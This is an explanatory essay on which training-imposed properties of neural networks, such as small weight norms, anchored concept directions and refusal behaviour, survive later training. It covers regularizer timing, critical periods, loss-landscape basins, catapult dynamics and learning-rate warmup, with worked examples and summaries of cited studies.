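# When in training imposed internal structure holds and when optimization erodes it

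## What it means for training to install, keep or lose structure

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps, called weights, determine what the network does. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, has billions of weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly, hundreds of thousands of times, until the network does its task well. A language model's task is to predict how a text continues.

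Developers usually want more from training than a network that does its main task. They may want the weights to stay small, a particular concept to sit at a known place inside the network, or the finished assistant to refuse requests for help with a poison. Imposed structure is any such property that developers deliberately train into the weights, the internal representations or the behaviour, beyond what the main task requires. Training usually continues afterwards with other data and other goals, and every further step can change any weight in the network. Some imposed structure survives this and some disappears. The question is which structure remains after the training pressure that imposed it stops or the objective changes, and why.

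### A single training step

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing during training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

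The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way downhill. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, write the rule as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a batch of text, so each step is somewhat noisy. The batches can be large: *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives about 34 million tokens per step for its biggest model.

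To impose structure, developers can add a regularizer to this objective:

total loss = task loss + λ · R(w)

R is large when the network lacks the chosen property, and λ sets how much weight R has in the loss. Setting λ to zero ends the pressure toward that property. A change to the training data can create the same pressure without an extra term, in which case the pressure ends when the data change again.

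### Schedules and stages

The learning rate does not stay fixed. A common schedule has three phases. During warmup the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, during the stable phase it stays there, and during decay it falls again. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the phases as a formula:

- warmup: η = η_max · t / T_warmup
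- stable phase: η = η_max
- decay: η falls in a straight line from η_max to α · η_max

They put α, the fraction of the peak at which the rate ends, between 0 and 0.1 in current practice. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, describes a run over 20 trillion tokens. Warmup took the first 200 billion tokens, one percent of the run. The rate then stayed at its peak until the last 5 trillion tokens, over which it fell to a hundredth of the peak. Other schedules, such as the cosine schedule, have no stable phase and lower the rate gradually after warmup.

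A language model is also trained in several stages, each starting from the weights from the previous stage. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large corpus of text such as web pages, books and code. Midtraining continues with the same objective on a smaller, more selective set of documents, often longer ones. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for its own answers.

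The proportions vary a good deal between developers. The table draws on *K2-Horizon*; *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI; and the counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Midtraining includes the stages that teach a model to handle long documents.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
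|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 15.1 trillion tokens (87%) | 1.9 trillion (11%) | 330 billion (2%), supervised part only |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 5.93 trillion (97%) | 150 billion (2%) | 45 billion (under 1%) |
| An open model post-trained on the SmolTalk2 dataset | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 37.5 billion (0.3%) |

A model's ability to refuse requests, or to follow instructions at all, traditionally comes mostly from the last column, but some developers now start earlier. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as further training of a base model, generally before any fine-tuning, on documents about the facts, rules or motives that should influence its later conduct. These documents look like ordinary pretraining text, without the user-and-assistant format of instruction data.

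The learning-rate schedule and the training stage tend to change together, which complicates any comparison of early with late training. In the Nemotron run, the data mixture shifted from variety towards quality after about 15 trillion tokens, which is also when the learning rate began to decay. K2-Horizon's largest model instead kept its learning rate at the peak until the end of pretraining, and its last four checkpoints were then averaged, which acts somewhat like a decay. At the start of midtraining, the rate climbed back to the pretraining peak over 1,250 steps, then fell slowly to a tenth of it. A document used late in training therefore coincides with a falling learning rate in the Nemotron run, but may coincide with the peak rate in the K2-Horizon run.

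### Three kinds of imposed structure

The simplest kind of structure is a property of the weights. The usual example is a small norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Developers often obtain it through weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each step. In the K2-Horizon run, the product of peak learning rate and decay coefficient is about one hundred-thousandth. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to 37 percent of its value in roughly 98,000 steps, a little over a fifth of pretraining. In practice weights do receive gradients, so their size settles where gradient updates and decay balance, and removing the decay removes that balance.

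Another kind of structure concerns the layout of internal representations. As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, with the point lying further along it the more the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form of this idea, that networks represent all features this way, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. These directions often arise without intervention. They become imposed structure when a developer picks one in advance, for example by reserving a single axis in one layer for "this text is about poisons" and penalising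 the network whenever the concept shows up elsewhere.

The third kind of structure is a behavioural disposition, and the standard example is refusing harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of refusals or reward it for refusing. This specifies the output but not how the network produces it. Very different sets of weights can produce the same refusals, so the behaviour may persist even if the mechanism behind it changes completely. Conversely, a network may keep an orderly internal representation of harmful requests but stop refusing them.

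Structure of any kind might stay after the pressure that installed it ends, for several reasons. The new objective may also reward it. The new gradients may not point away from it, so the weights remain where the old pressure put them. Nearby weight settings may do worse on the current task, which makes it harder for training to move away. Timing may also matter, because a temporary influence during a critical period has a lasting effect that the same influence does not have later.

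### Basins and sharpness

The idea that leaving a structure can raise the loss can be pictured geometrically. For a network with just one weight, the loss landscape is a curve with the weight on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. Training behaves like a ball that moves down this curve in jumps. If the curve has a wide trough with a nearly flat floor, the ball can move around the floor with little change in loss, and it leaves only if something pushes it up a wall. Such a trough is called a basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) defines a basin more precisely for real networks. Most points in a basin must have a loss close to the basin's average, and the loss must rise both when random noise is added to those points and when a step is taken outward along the straight line through two of them.

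With billions of weights, nobody can draw the whole loss surface, so researchers draw slices. They choose a direction δ, move the weights θ by varying amounts α, and plot the loss at θ + αδ. The shape of the slice depends on the direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a slice in a random direction, which represents most directions, from a slice in the worst direction an optimizer can find. A basin that looks wide in the first slice can end abruptly in the second. The shape also depends on what is plotted. Chen and colleagues plot benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong and tend to give a flat basin with abrupt edges, whereas a likelihood-based measure gives a smooth curve over the same weights. Each ability also has its own landscape, so a step that hardly changes next-token prediction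 may move the weights out of the region where the model refuses harmful requests.

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves. In the one-weight picture, let the loss near the bottom of a valley be ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S the curvature. (That the cost grows with curvature and with the square of the distance is also the core of the usual formula for forgetting.) Gradient descent then gives

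x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and S = 5, each step halves the ball's distance to the bottom. With S = 15, each step overshoots but lands half as far away on the other side, so the ball still settles. With S = 25, it lands one and a half times as far away, and the next step takes it further still. The limit is S = 2/η, which is 20 here, and the ball can't settle in a narrower valley unless the learning rate is lowered. For a network with many weights, Cohen and colleagues define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. Real losses are not quadratic, so 2/η is only a local guide to what happens.

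Curvature can differ greatly between directions, which suggests how the learning rate schedule might work. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the pretraining loss resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high, but they also move quickly downstream. Decay damps the bouncing and lets them settle close to the river. If this picture is right, a regularizer active during the stable phase acts on a rather different motion from one active during decay.

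### Measuring what survived

The obvious check is to test the model's behaviour. For refusals, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share with which it complies. The score covers only the requests in the set, and a model that refuses them in English chat may comply in another language or when running as an agent. What a model says about a rule and whether it follows the rule also need separate tests. Baines and colleagues train models on a fictional charter for shipping dispatchers. They ask the models about the charter in one test, and in another they have the models choose between a cheap crew and the crew that the charter requires.

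A bad score can mean either that the structure has been erased from the network or that it has been overridden, meaning it is still present but no longer controls the output. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a study of attempts to remove knowledge from language models, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that small weight changes near the output can ruin test scores while leaving the features in earlier layers intact.

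A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from a layer's activations rather than the network's output. High accuracy shows that the information is there. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, stresses, it does not show that the network uses it. The survey recommends a control in which the probe learns random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real property means little. Researchers can also delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the output changes, although an unchanged output may just mean that the network holds a second copy of the information.

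Low probe accuracy does not prove that a network lacks a structure, because the network may encode it in different terms from those the probe tests. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on Othello moves. Probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent, so the network did represent the board. High accuracy can also mislead when developers have fixed a concept to one direction. A new probe fitted after later training will find the concept even if it has moved, so only the original probe, left unchanged, tests whether the concept is still in its assigned direction.

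One can also measure how far the representations as a whole have moved, without tracking particular concepts. A popular measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It runs the same inputs through the old and new networks, computes how similar each pair of inputs' representations is within each network, and compares the two sets of similarities on a scale from 0 to 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the score does not change if the whole space rotates or stretches evenly. This is useful for comparing unrelated networks but a serious weakness for checking imposed layouts, since a rotation can move a concept off its reserved axis and leave CKA at 1. CKA can also change when the networks' function hardly does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes work that pushed CKA to values chosen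 in advance with little effect on function.

The distance between old and new weights can be misleading because, as the slices showed, a long move in a harmless direction may matter less than a short one towards the cliff. Fisher information helps somewhat because it measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights.

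The last method is to measure how much training it takes to bring the lost behaviour back. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the altered model briefly, on no more data than the removal used, and call the loss reversible if performance returns almost to its original level. But training can also teach a behaviour from scratch, so the number of examples needed has to be compared with the number needed by a similar network that never had the behaviour. If that network needs two thousand examples and the altered one needs twenty, the altered network kept some of what produced the behaviour. Xu and colleagues fine-tune on the removed material, on related material that the model was meant to keep, or on unrelated text. Recovery is easiest to get by training on the removed material, but it is also hardest to interpret there, because the training may have taught the behaviour again. Recovery after training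 on unrelated text is difficult to explain unless the behaviour was still in the network.

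## What happens when a regularizer is applied early, late or switched off

Regularizers are convenient for studying whether imposed structure persists, because a developer can switch one off at any step and leave the rest of the training setup unchanged. Some of the effects of switching one off appear even in a model with a single weight.

### A model with one weight

The model is only an illustration. Let the task loss be a·x²/2, so that the task alone would pull the weight x to zero, and let a regularizer add λ(x − c)²/2, which pulls x towards a chosen value c (in concept anchoring, the place a developer has reserved for a concept). The constant a is the curvature of the task loss. The two pulls cancel where a·x + λ(x − c) = 0, so training settles at

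x* = λc / (a + λ)

With c = λ = 1, x settles at 0.999 if a = 0.001 and at 0.91 if a = 0.1. The two cases look much alike while the regularizer is on. After its removal each step multiplies x by (1 − ηa), and over many small steps this gives

x ≈ x* · exp(−a · sum of the learning rates since removal)

A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give a summed learning rate of 100. For a = 0.001, the exponent is −0.1 and about 90 percent of x survives. For a = 0.1, the exponent is −10 and almost nothing survives. Time in this formula is the summed learning rate, so a million steps at 0.0001 erode x as much as a thousand steps at 0.1.

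Installing something late runs into the same arithmetic. If x starts at zero and the remaining learning rates sum to S when the regularizer comes on, x ends at

x* · (1 − exp(−(a + λ)S))

A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 give S = 0.01, and x covers one percent of the distance. The exponent contains a + λ during installation but only a after removal, so the structure is installed much faster than it is lost. With a = 0.001 and λ = 1, x gets halfway to its target when the learning rates sum to about 0.7. After removal, they must sum to about 690 before x falls halfway back.

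This loss has a single valley, so with enough further training x always ends at the bottom, whatever happened before. A simple model of the many valleys in a neural network's loss is (x² − 1)²/4, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0. If training starts on the hilltop with a regularizer −h·x, which pushes x to the right, any positive h sends x into the valley at 1, where it stays after h returns to zero. If x has already settled at −1, a small h only shifts the bottom of that valley slightly, and h has to exceed 0.385 before the valley disappears and x moves to the other one. A regularizer applied early can therefore determine which valley x ends up in. Unlike the displacement in the one-valley model, this effect doesn't fade with further training unless the steps are large or noisy enough to carry x over the hill.

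### Weight decay and augmentation in image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested both kinds of timing on real networks. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They studied weight decay and data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the images). In separate runs, they removed the regularizer partway through training, started it late, or applied it only during a 50-epoch window. While testing one regularizer, they kept the other on throughout.

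The table gives their results for weight decay in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 percent every epoch, so early epochs moved the weights much more than late ones. The last column, calculated from that schedule, is the share of the run's total learning rate that came from epochs with weight decay.

| Weight decay active | Result | Share of total learning rate |
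|---|---|---|
| Throughout | about 5% test error | 100% |
| Epochs 0 to 100 | about 5% test error | 95% |
| Epoch 50 to the end | about 7% test error | 22% |
| Epochs 0 to 50 | 1.92 points more accurate than with none | 78% |
| Epochs 25 to 75 | 1.39 points more accurate than with none | 37% |
| Epochs 50 to 100 | 0.24 points more accurate than with none | 17% |

Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised the test error from about 5 to about 7 percent, roughly the same as using no weight decay. Removing it after 100 epochs did not measurably raise the error, and All-CNN did slightly better when its regularizer was removed at epoch 75. The training loss reached practically zero in every run, so the networks differed only in how well they handled new images.

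Weight decay keeps the norm of the weights small. After it was removed, the norm changed noticeably but test accuracy did not. In the window experiments, the network with weight decay in epochs 0 to 50 ended with a larger norm than the one with weight decay in epochs 25 to 75, but was more accurate. The benefit therefore can't come from a small final norm. Weight decay must have influenced something earlier in training that did not depend on the norm afterwards.

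Golatkar and colleagues think this is the choice of region. They projected each run's path onto the two directions in which the weights varied most. Runs where weight decay was switched off at epoch 25 or 50 went to different parts of the plane, while runs where it was switched off at epoch 75 or later ended at different points in one area. This fits the two-valley picture, but a two-dimensional projection of millions of weights is rather weak evidence about basins.

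By contrast, 50 epochs of data augmentation helped about equally at any point in training, and the training paths ended in a similar area regardless of when augmentation stopped. In versions of the networks without batch normalization (a component that rescales the activations inside a network), the middle epochs mattered most. One plausible reason for the difference from weight decay is that augmentation supplies new images, which a network can still learn from later, whereas weight decay supplies no information about the task and can only alter how the network learns. Whatever the reason, one can't transfer a deadline found for one regularizer to another.

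### Was it the early epochs or the high learning rate?

In these runs, the early epochs also had a high learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rate that dropped tenfold every 60 epochs and saw the same pattern, but that schedule puts about 90 percent of the total learning rate into the first 60 epochs, so it hardly separates the effect of timing from that of the learning rate. They also tried a constant rate, which would separate them, but the result was inconclusive because test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules.

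A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper raised a related objection in a published review. The norms of the late-regularized networks were still falling at the end of training, which suggests that training was too short for weight decay to take full effect. The reviewer also suspected that weight decay could change little after epoch 100 because the network was already close to its final solution. By a rough calculation from the ResNet-18 settings, weight decay from epoch 50 onward would shrink a weight that received no other gradient to about a quarter of its value, counting the tenfold boost that momentum gives to a steady gradient. From epoch 100 onward, it would shrink the weight only to about three quarters. The objection is therefore strong for the latest starts and weaker for the start at epoch 50, where the error had already risen to 7 percent.

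Weight decay may also work partly by changing the effective learning rate. Batch normalization makes a network's output insensitive to the overall scale of most weights, so a step of a given length changes the output more when the weights are small. Golatkar and colleagues measured the effective learning rate as the learning rate η divided by the squared norm of the weights. Its average over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with final accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the last 100. But the early advantage of weight decay also appeared in networks without batch normalization, so the effective learning rate can't be the entire explanation.

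Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) provide better evidence that early training matters in its own right in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They modelled their experiment on research with kittens, which never develop normal sight in an eye that stays covered during early life. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then trained All-CNN on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs. Every network then trained on sharp images for another 160 epochs, so all saw the same amount of good data. If the blur lasted beyond 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high. A blur lasting only 40 epochs did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was improving rapidly, and almost none when it began after accuracy had levelled off.

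This critical period also appeared when Achille and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, though over a longer time, so a falling rate can't be its only cause. It appeared with a different optimizer and in a network without convolutions. Stronger weight decay made it longer and less sharp.

The damage depended on the kind of fault. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels left no lasting damage. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, presumably because a network learns nothing from noise but learns to ignore fine detail when trained on blurred images. Achille and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's weights affected the output. They found that networks trained on blurred images relied on their upper layers, and that the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after a late switch to sharp images. A network does not have to rebuild its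 layers in this way to cope with upside-down images.

Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which rose during the rapid phase of learning and then fell, closely following the network's sensitivity to blur. Fisher information isn't a reliable gauge of how well training is going, because its relationship to performance differed between the two studies. Achille and colleagues' damaged networks had unusually high Fisher information, whereas in Golatkar and colleagues' runs the networks with the highest peak were the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.92.

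### Critical periods in deep linear networks

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied why critical periods occur, using a network simple enough to solve with equations. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could compute the same output, but it would train differently, because in a deep linear network the gradient for each matrix depends on all the others.

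Their network has two pathways, A and B, comparable to two eyes, and adds their outputs together. The task consists of several independent features, each with a strength S (a singular value of the matrix that the network has to learn). If the starting weights are suitably aligned, the network learns each feature separately. Write k_A and k_B for what the two pathways contribute to one feature. Training ends when k_A + k_B = S. For pathways with D layers of equal scale, the equations reduce to

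dk_A/dt = D · k_A^(2 − 2/D) · (S − k_A − k_B)

up to a constant factor, with the same equation for B when A and B are exchanged. The last bracket is the remaining error, which the pathways share. The power of k_A comes from the other layers of the pathway: each layer learns in proportion to how much signal the others already transmit.

We can calculate the effect of depth with these equations. Suppose S is 10, both pathways start at 0.01, and B is blocked until A reaches 1. B is then released, and training continues until no error remains.

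- With one layer per pathway, the exponent is zero and both grow at the same speed from then on. A ends at 5.5 and B at 4.5.
- With two layers, growth is proportional to size, so A keeps its hundredfold lead and ends at 9.9, with B at 0.1.
- With four layers, the lead itself grows. B ends at 0.0115, barely above where it started.

B doesn't learn the feature because A has already removed the error B would have learned from, even though B is undamaged and its learning rate is as high as A's. A block that comes after the network has learned the feature changes nothing for the same reason, since the bracket is already close to zero. A block in the middle of training affects only weak features, because the network learns strong ones first. Kleinman and colleagues confirmed all three cases in a network with four layers per pathway and a constant learning rate, and saw similar behaviour after adding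 common nonlinearities.

Another simulation blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning one feature. Once unblocked, B learned only that feature. This matches a 1972 animal experiment in which a covered eye recovered vision only in the part of the visual field where the other eye was injured. A late start therefore doesn't prevent learning as long as earlier training has left some error to correct.

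Together, the two pathways in this network always end up computing the same function, so the model can't be used to study accuracy on new data. To study that, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network sees some entries of a table and fills in the rest. This is feasible if the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all its entries. They trained networks on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a rank-10 table, then switched to a rank-5 table. Networks with two or three layers filled in the new table worse the longer they had trained on the old one. These networks had learned ten patterns, and after the switch they could fit the visible entries without losing the extra ones. A one-layer network showed no such effect, but only because it never learns anything about the hidden entries.

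Starting with a rank-2 table did no harm. The effect also vanished when the networks trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries, because the new data left only one good solution. In terms of the one-weight model, the visible entries curve the loss in some directions and leave it flat in others, and the effects of earlier training can persist only in the flat directions. The more completely the later data determine the solution, the less of an early influence survives.

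Depth can also preserve the effect of a regularizer directly. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, proved this for a family of models. The simplest has one effective weight x, the product of two trained weights, m and w. The task gradient changes m in proportion to w and w in proportion to m, so these changes cancel out in the difference g = m² − w². Only weight decay changes g, shrinking it exponentially. When weight decay stops, g stays at its reduced value because the task gradient cannot restore it.

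The value of g matters because x moves at a speed proportional to √(g² + 4x²). With g = 1, a product at x = 0 moves about half as fast as one at x = 1. Once weight decay has cut g to 0.01, it moves two hundred times more slowly than one at x = 1. Products near zero then tend to stay there, so training favours solutions with few large entries, even long after the regularizer is switched off. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and matrices with a special structure, which real networks lack, but Jacobs and colleagues saw a similar effect in experiments. They fine-tuned an image model for 300 epochs, switched weight decay off at epoch 150, and tracked how far a few directions dominated its attention matrices. That dominance weakened after the switch, but the model could be over one percentage point more accurate than models with constant weight decay and the same level of dominance. ResNet-18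 likewise kept some of the benefit as its norm drifted back.

### Detecting the end of a critical period

If a regularizer matters only until some epoch, developers would like to know when they have reached it. *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple test. After every epoch, the test computes the cosine distance between the network's weights, treated as one vector, and the random starting weights. This distance measures how far the vector has turned. The test scales both the distance and the epoch number by their maximum, fits a line to the last five epochs, and marks the critical period as over when the line's angle drops below 45 degrees. On these axes, 45 degrees corresponds roughly to the average turning speed over the whole run, so the period ends when the weights start turning more slowly than average.

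To check the rule, the researchers trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of each image, then switched back to one copy partway through. They did 200 full runs, one for each possible switching epoch, and epoch 24 appeared to give the best compromise between accuracy and compute. The angle also dropped below 45 degrees at epoch 24. The learning rate was constant until epoch 100, so its decay did not cause the drop.

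It is less certain how far the rule generalizes. In the 200 runs, keeping the extra copies until about epoch 60 produced slightly better models, so the choice of epoch 24 is partly a judgement about training time. With a larger network, the rule saved 49 to 66 percent of training time on five image collections. Accuracy rose by about one point on satellite photographs but fell by 2.36 points on CIFAR-100, a large drop given that the extra copies had improved ResNet-32 by only about one point. The choice of 45 degrees is based on the paper's early experiments, not on theory.

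The idea of a deadline has limits, because very late training, at a very low learning rate, can still matter when the network has been short of data. Fukase and colleagues also cut the data to one percent after the critical period, which lowered accuracy. Restoring all the data for just the final epoch recovered up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on CIFAR-100.

### Evidence from language models

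*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test in a language model. It studies BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads, the components through which a word draws on other words, suddenly begin to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues added a regularizer that penalized attention between grammatically connected words and switched it off at different training steps.

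With the penalty on throughout, the model developed another strategy at about step 6,000 and never acquired the specialized heads. After 100,000 steps it judged 67 percent of grammatical test pairs correctly, compared with 74 percent for normal training. When the penalty was removed at step 3,000, the specialized heads appeared sooner and more strongly, and the loss was slightly lower (1.75 compared with 1.77), although this advantage faded in longer training. When the penalty stayed on well after the other strategy appeared, the sudden specialization never occurred. Removing it during the transition produced the worst models on every measure.

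Chen and colleagues obtained the same results when they compared all models exactly 50,000 steps after the removal, so a lack of training time does not explain why the late removals failed. The pattern resembles the race between two pathways, in which the one that reduces the error first leaves less for the other to learn. But this regularizer suppressed a structure that would otherwise have arisen. The result shows that suppressing a structure early can make its absence permanent, but does not quite show that a structure imposed early will last.

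Language models don't have critical periods for everything. People generally learn a second language less well the later they begin. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) looks for similar effects in models and finds that a first language tends to help a model learn a second, but that the model can lose the first if training on it stops.

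The effect of individual training examples also fades. In the usual optimizer for language models, weight decay multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by (1 − ηλ) at each step, so the fraction of an update that remains is about exp(−λ · sum of the later learning rates). This is the one-weight model's formula for removal, with λ in place of a. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that real forgetting is even faster. They inserted test questions into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, four times each, which raised its scores on those questions by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 87 percent of the gain was gone. Given enough new text, a small model forgot even questions it had seen 144 times.

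The timing of an example also affects how well a model retains it. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024), which tracks how long models remember a particular batch of text, reports that they forget much more slowly near the end of training, probably because the learning rate is falling. However, Bordt and colleagues' models best retained the questions repeated throughout training, ahead of those concentrated at the end.

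The most thorough study of weight decay, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), varies its strength. It pretrains models of up to four billion weights with different decay coefficients, then fine-tunes them on twelve tasks, including one on safe answers. The standard coefficient is 0.1, but the best one for later reasoning tasks was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. In the longer run, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse (2.621 against 2.609) but improved performance after fine-tuning. The advantage held across changes to the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning, so the benefit of a regularizer applied in pretraining can last through a later training stage.

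Han and colleagues also found that linear probes predicted sentiment and topic more accurately from the strongly decayed models, and that these models overfitted their training text less. Either could explain why they adapt well. But each model had the same weight-decay coefficient throughout pretraining, so the study doesn't show whether strong decay in only the early, high-learning-rate part would have been enough, as it was for ResNet-18. The study also didn't measure what the models lost in fine-tuning. A model that learns safe answers more readily because it is easier to reshape might also lose them more easily in later training. Han and colleagues leave that trade-off between stability and plasticity to future work.

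## Warmup and high learning rates

In the weight-decay experiments on image classifiers, the early epochs also had the highest learning rate. Early training and high learning rates coincide less closely in language models, because the rate peaks only after warmup and often rises again when midtraining or another stage begins. Whether imposed structure survives such a rise depends on how large steps change the weights.

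### The catapult effect

If the curvature stayed fixed above the 2/η limit, the loss would grow without bound. But the curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move, which can keep training from diverging.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed how with a network small enough to solve exactly. It has two layers of n weights each. Its output f is their dot product divided by √n, the correct output is zero, and the loss is f²/2. The curvature λ is the sum of all squared weights divided by n. One step of gradient descent gives

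f(t+1) = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) · f(t)

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + (ηf²/n) · (ηλ − 4)

While f is small, the curvature λ hardly changes. If ηλ is above 2, f grows until f²/n is large enough to change λ noticeably. By the second equation, λ then falls as long as ηλ is below 4. The table shows one run, calculated from these equations with η = 0.1, n = 100 and starting values of f = 1 and λ = 30.

| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature λ |
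|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| 3 | −8.0 | 32 | 30.0 |
| 5 | −31 | 489 | 29.7 |
| 7 | −89 | 3,962 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 61 | 1,857 | 12.7 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 19 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

After 16 steps the loss is back where it started, but the weights are in a region more than ten times flatter, and the run then converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. With the same starting curvature, a learning rate below 0.067 causes no spike and leaves the curvature near 30, while a rate above 0.133 makes the run diverge.

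Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes in real image classifiers, although networks with the common ReLU activation tolerated rates up to about 12/λ instead of 4/λ. The spike in loss ended in fewer than ten steps. For a fixed number of steps, networks trained in the catapult range were always the most accurate. But a higher rate also moves the weights further in the same number of steps. When they compared networks at the same total learning rate, summed over steps, the advantage disappeared in one convolutional network and remained in a larger one. They used squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas language model developers normally use cross-entropy loss and an adaptive optimizer.

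### Why the rate rises slowly

*Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) later connected the catapult effect to warmup. It tracked sharpness as the learning rate η rose and found two patterns, depending on how the network was initialized. Networks with large initial outputs begin in a steep region, and their sharpness falls by itself early in training. A slow warmup gives it time to fall, so the catapults come late and are small. Networks with small initial outputs, including standard Transformers, begin in a flat region and grow sharper as they learn. Their sharpness rises until it meets the limit 2/η, which falls as η rises, and a series of small catapults then keeps it near that limit for the rest of warmup.

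Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, has a different limit because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Stability then depends on the curvature after this rescaling, which Kalra and Barkeshli call the preconditioned sharpness. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9 and gradients computed on all the data, the limit is 38/η, and smaller batches lower it. At the first step, many gradients are close to zero, and dividing by them makes the preconditioned sharpness extremely high. In one of their small networks, it started at around a million, while the limit at the target rate of 0.001 was 38,000. Without warmup, such a network has a large catapult immediately. Adam's running estimates then retain the huge gradients for a long time, which shrinks later steps and can stall training.

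It is less clear how closely large language models follow this account. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that there is no definitive proof that they do, but the evidence has grown. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports rising sharpness in a model with seven billion weights. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, give a theoretical argument for warmup that doesn't need catapults. They bound the curvature by a linear function of how far the loss is above its optimum, so larger steps become safe as the loss falls. This by itself produces a schedule like warmup.

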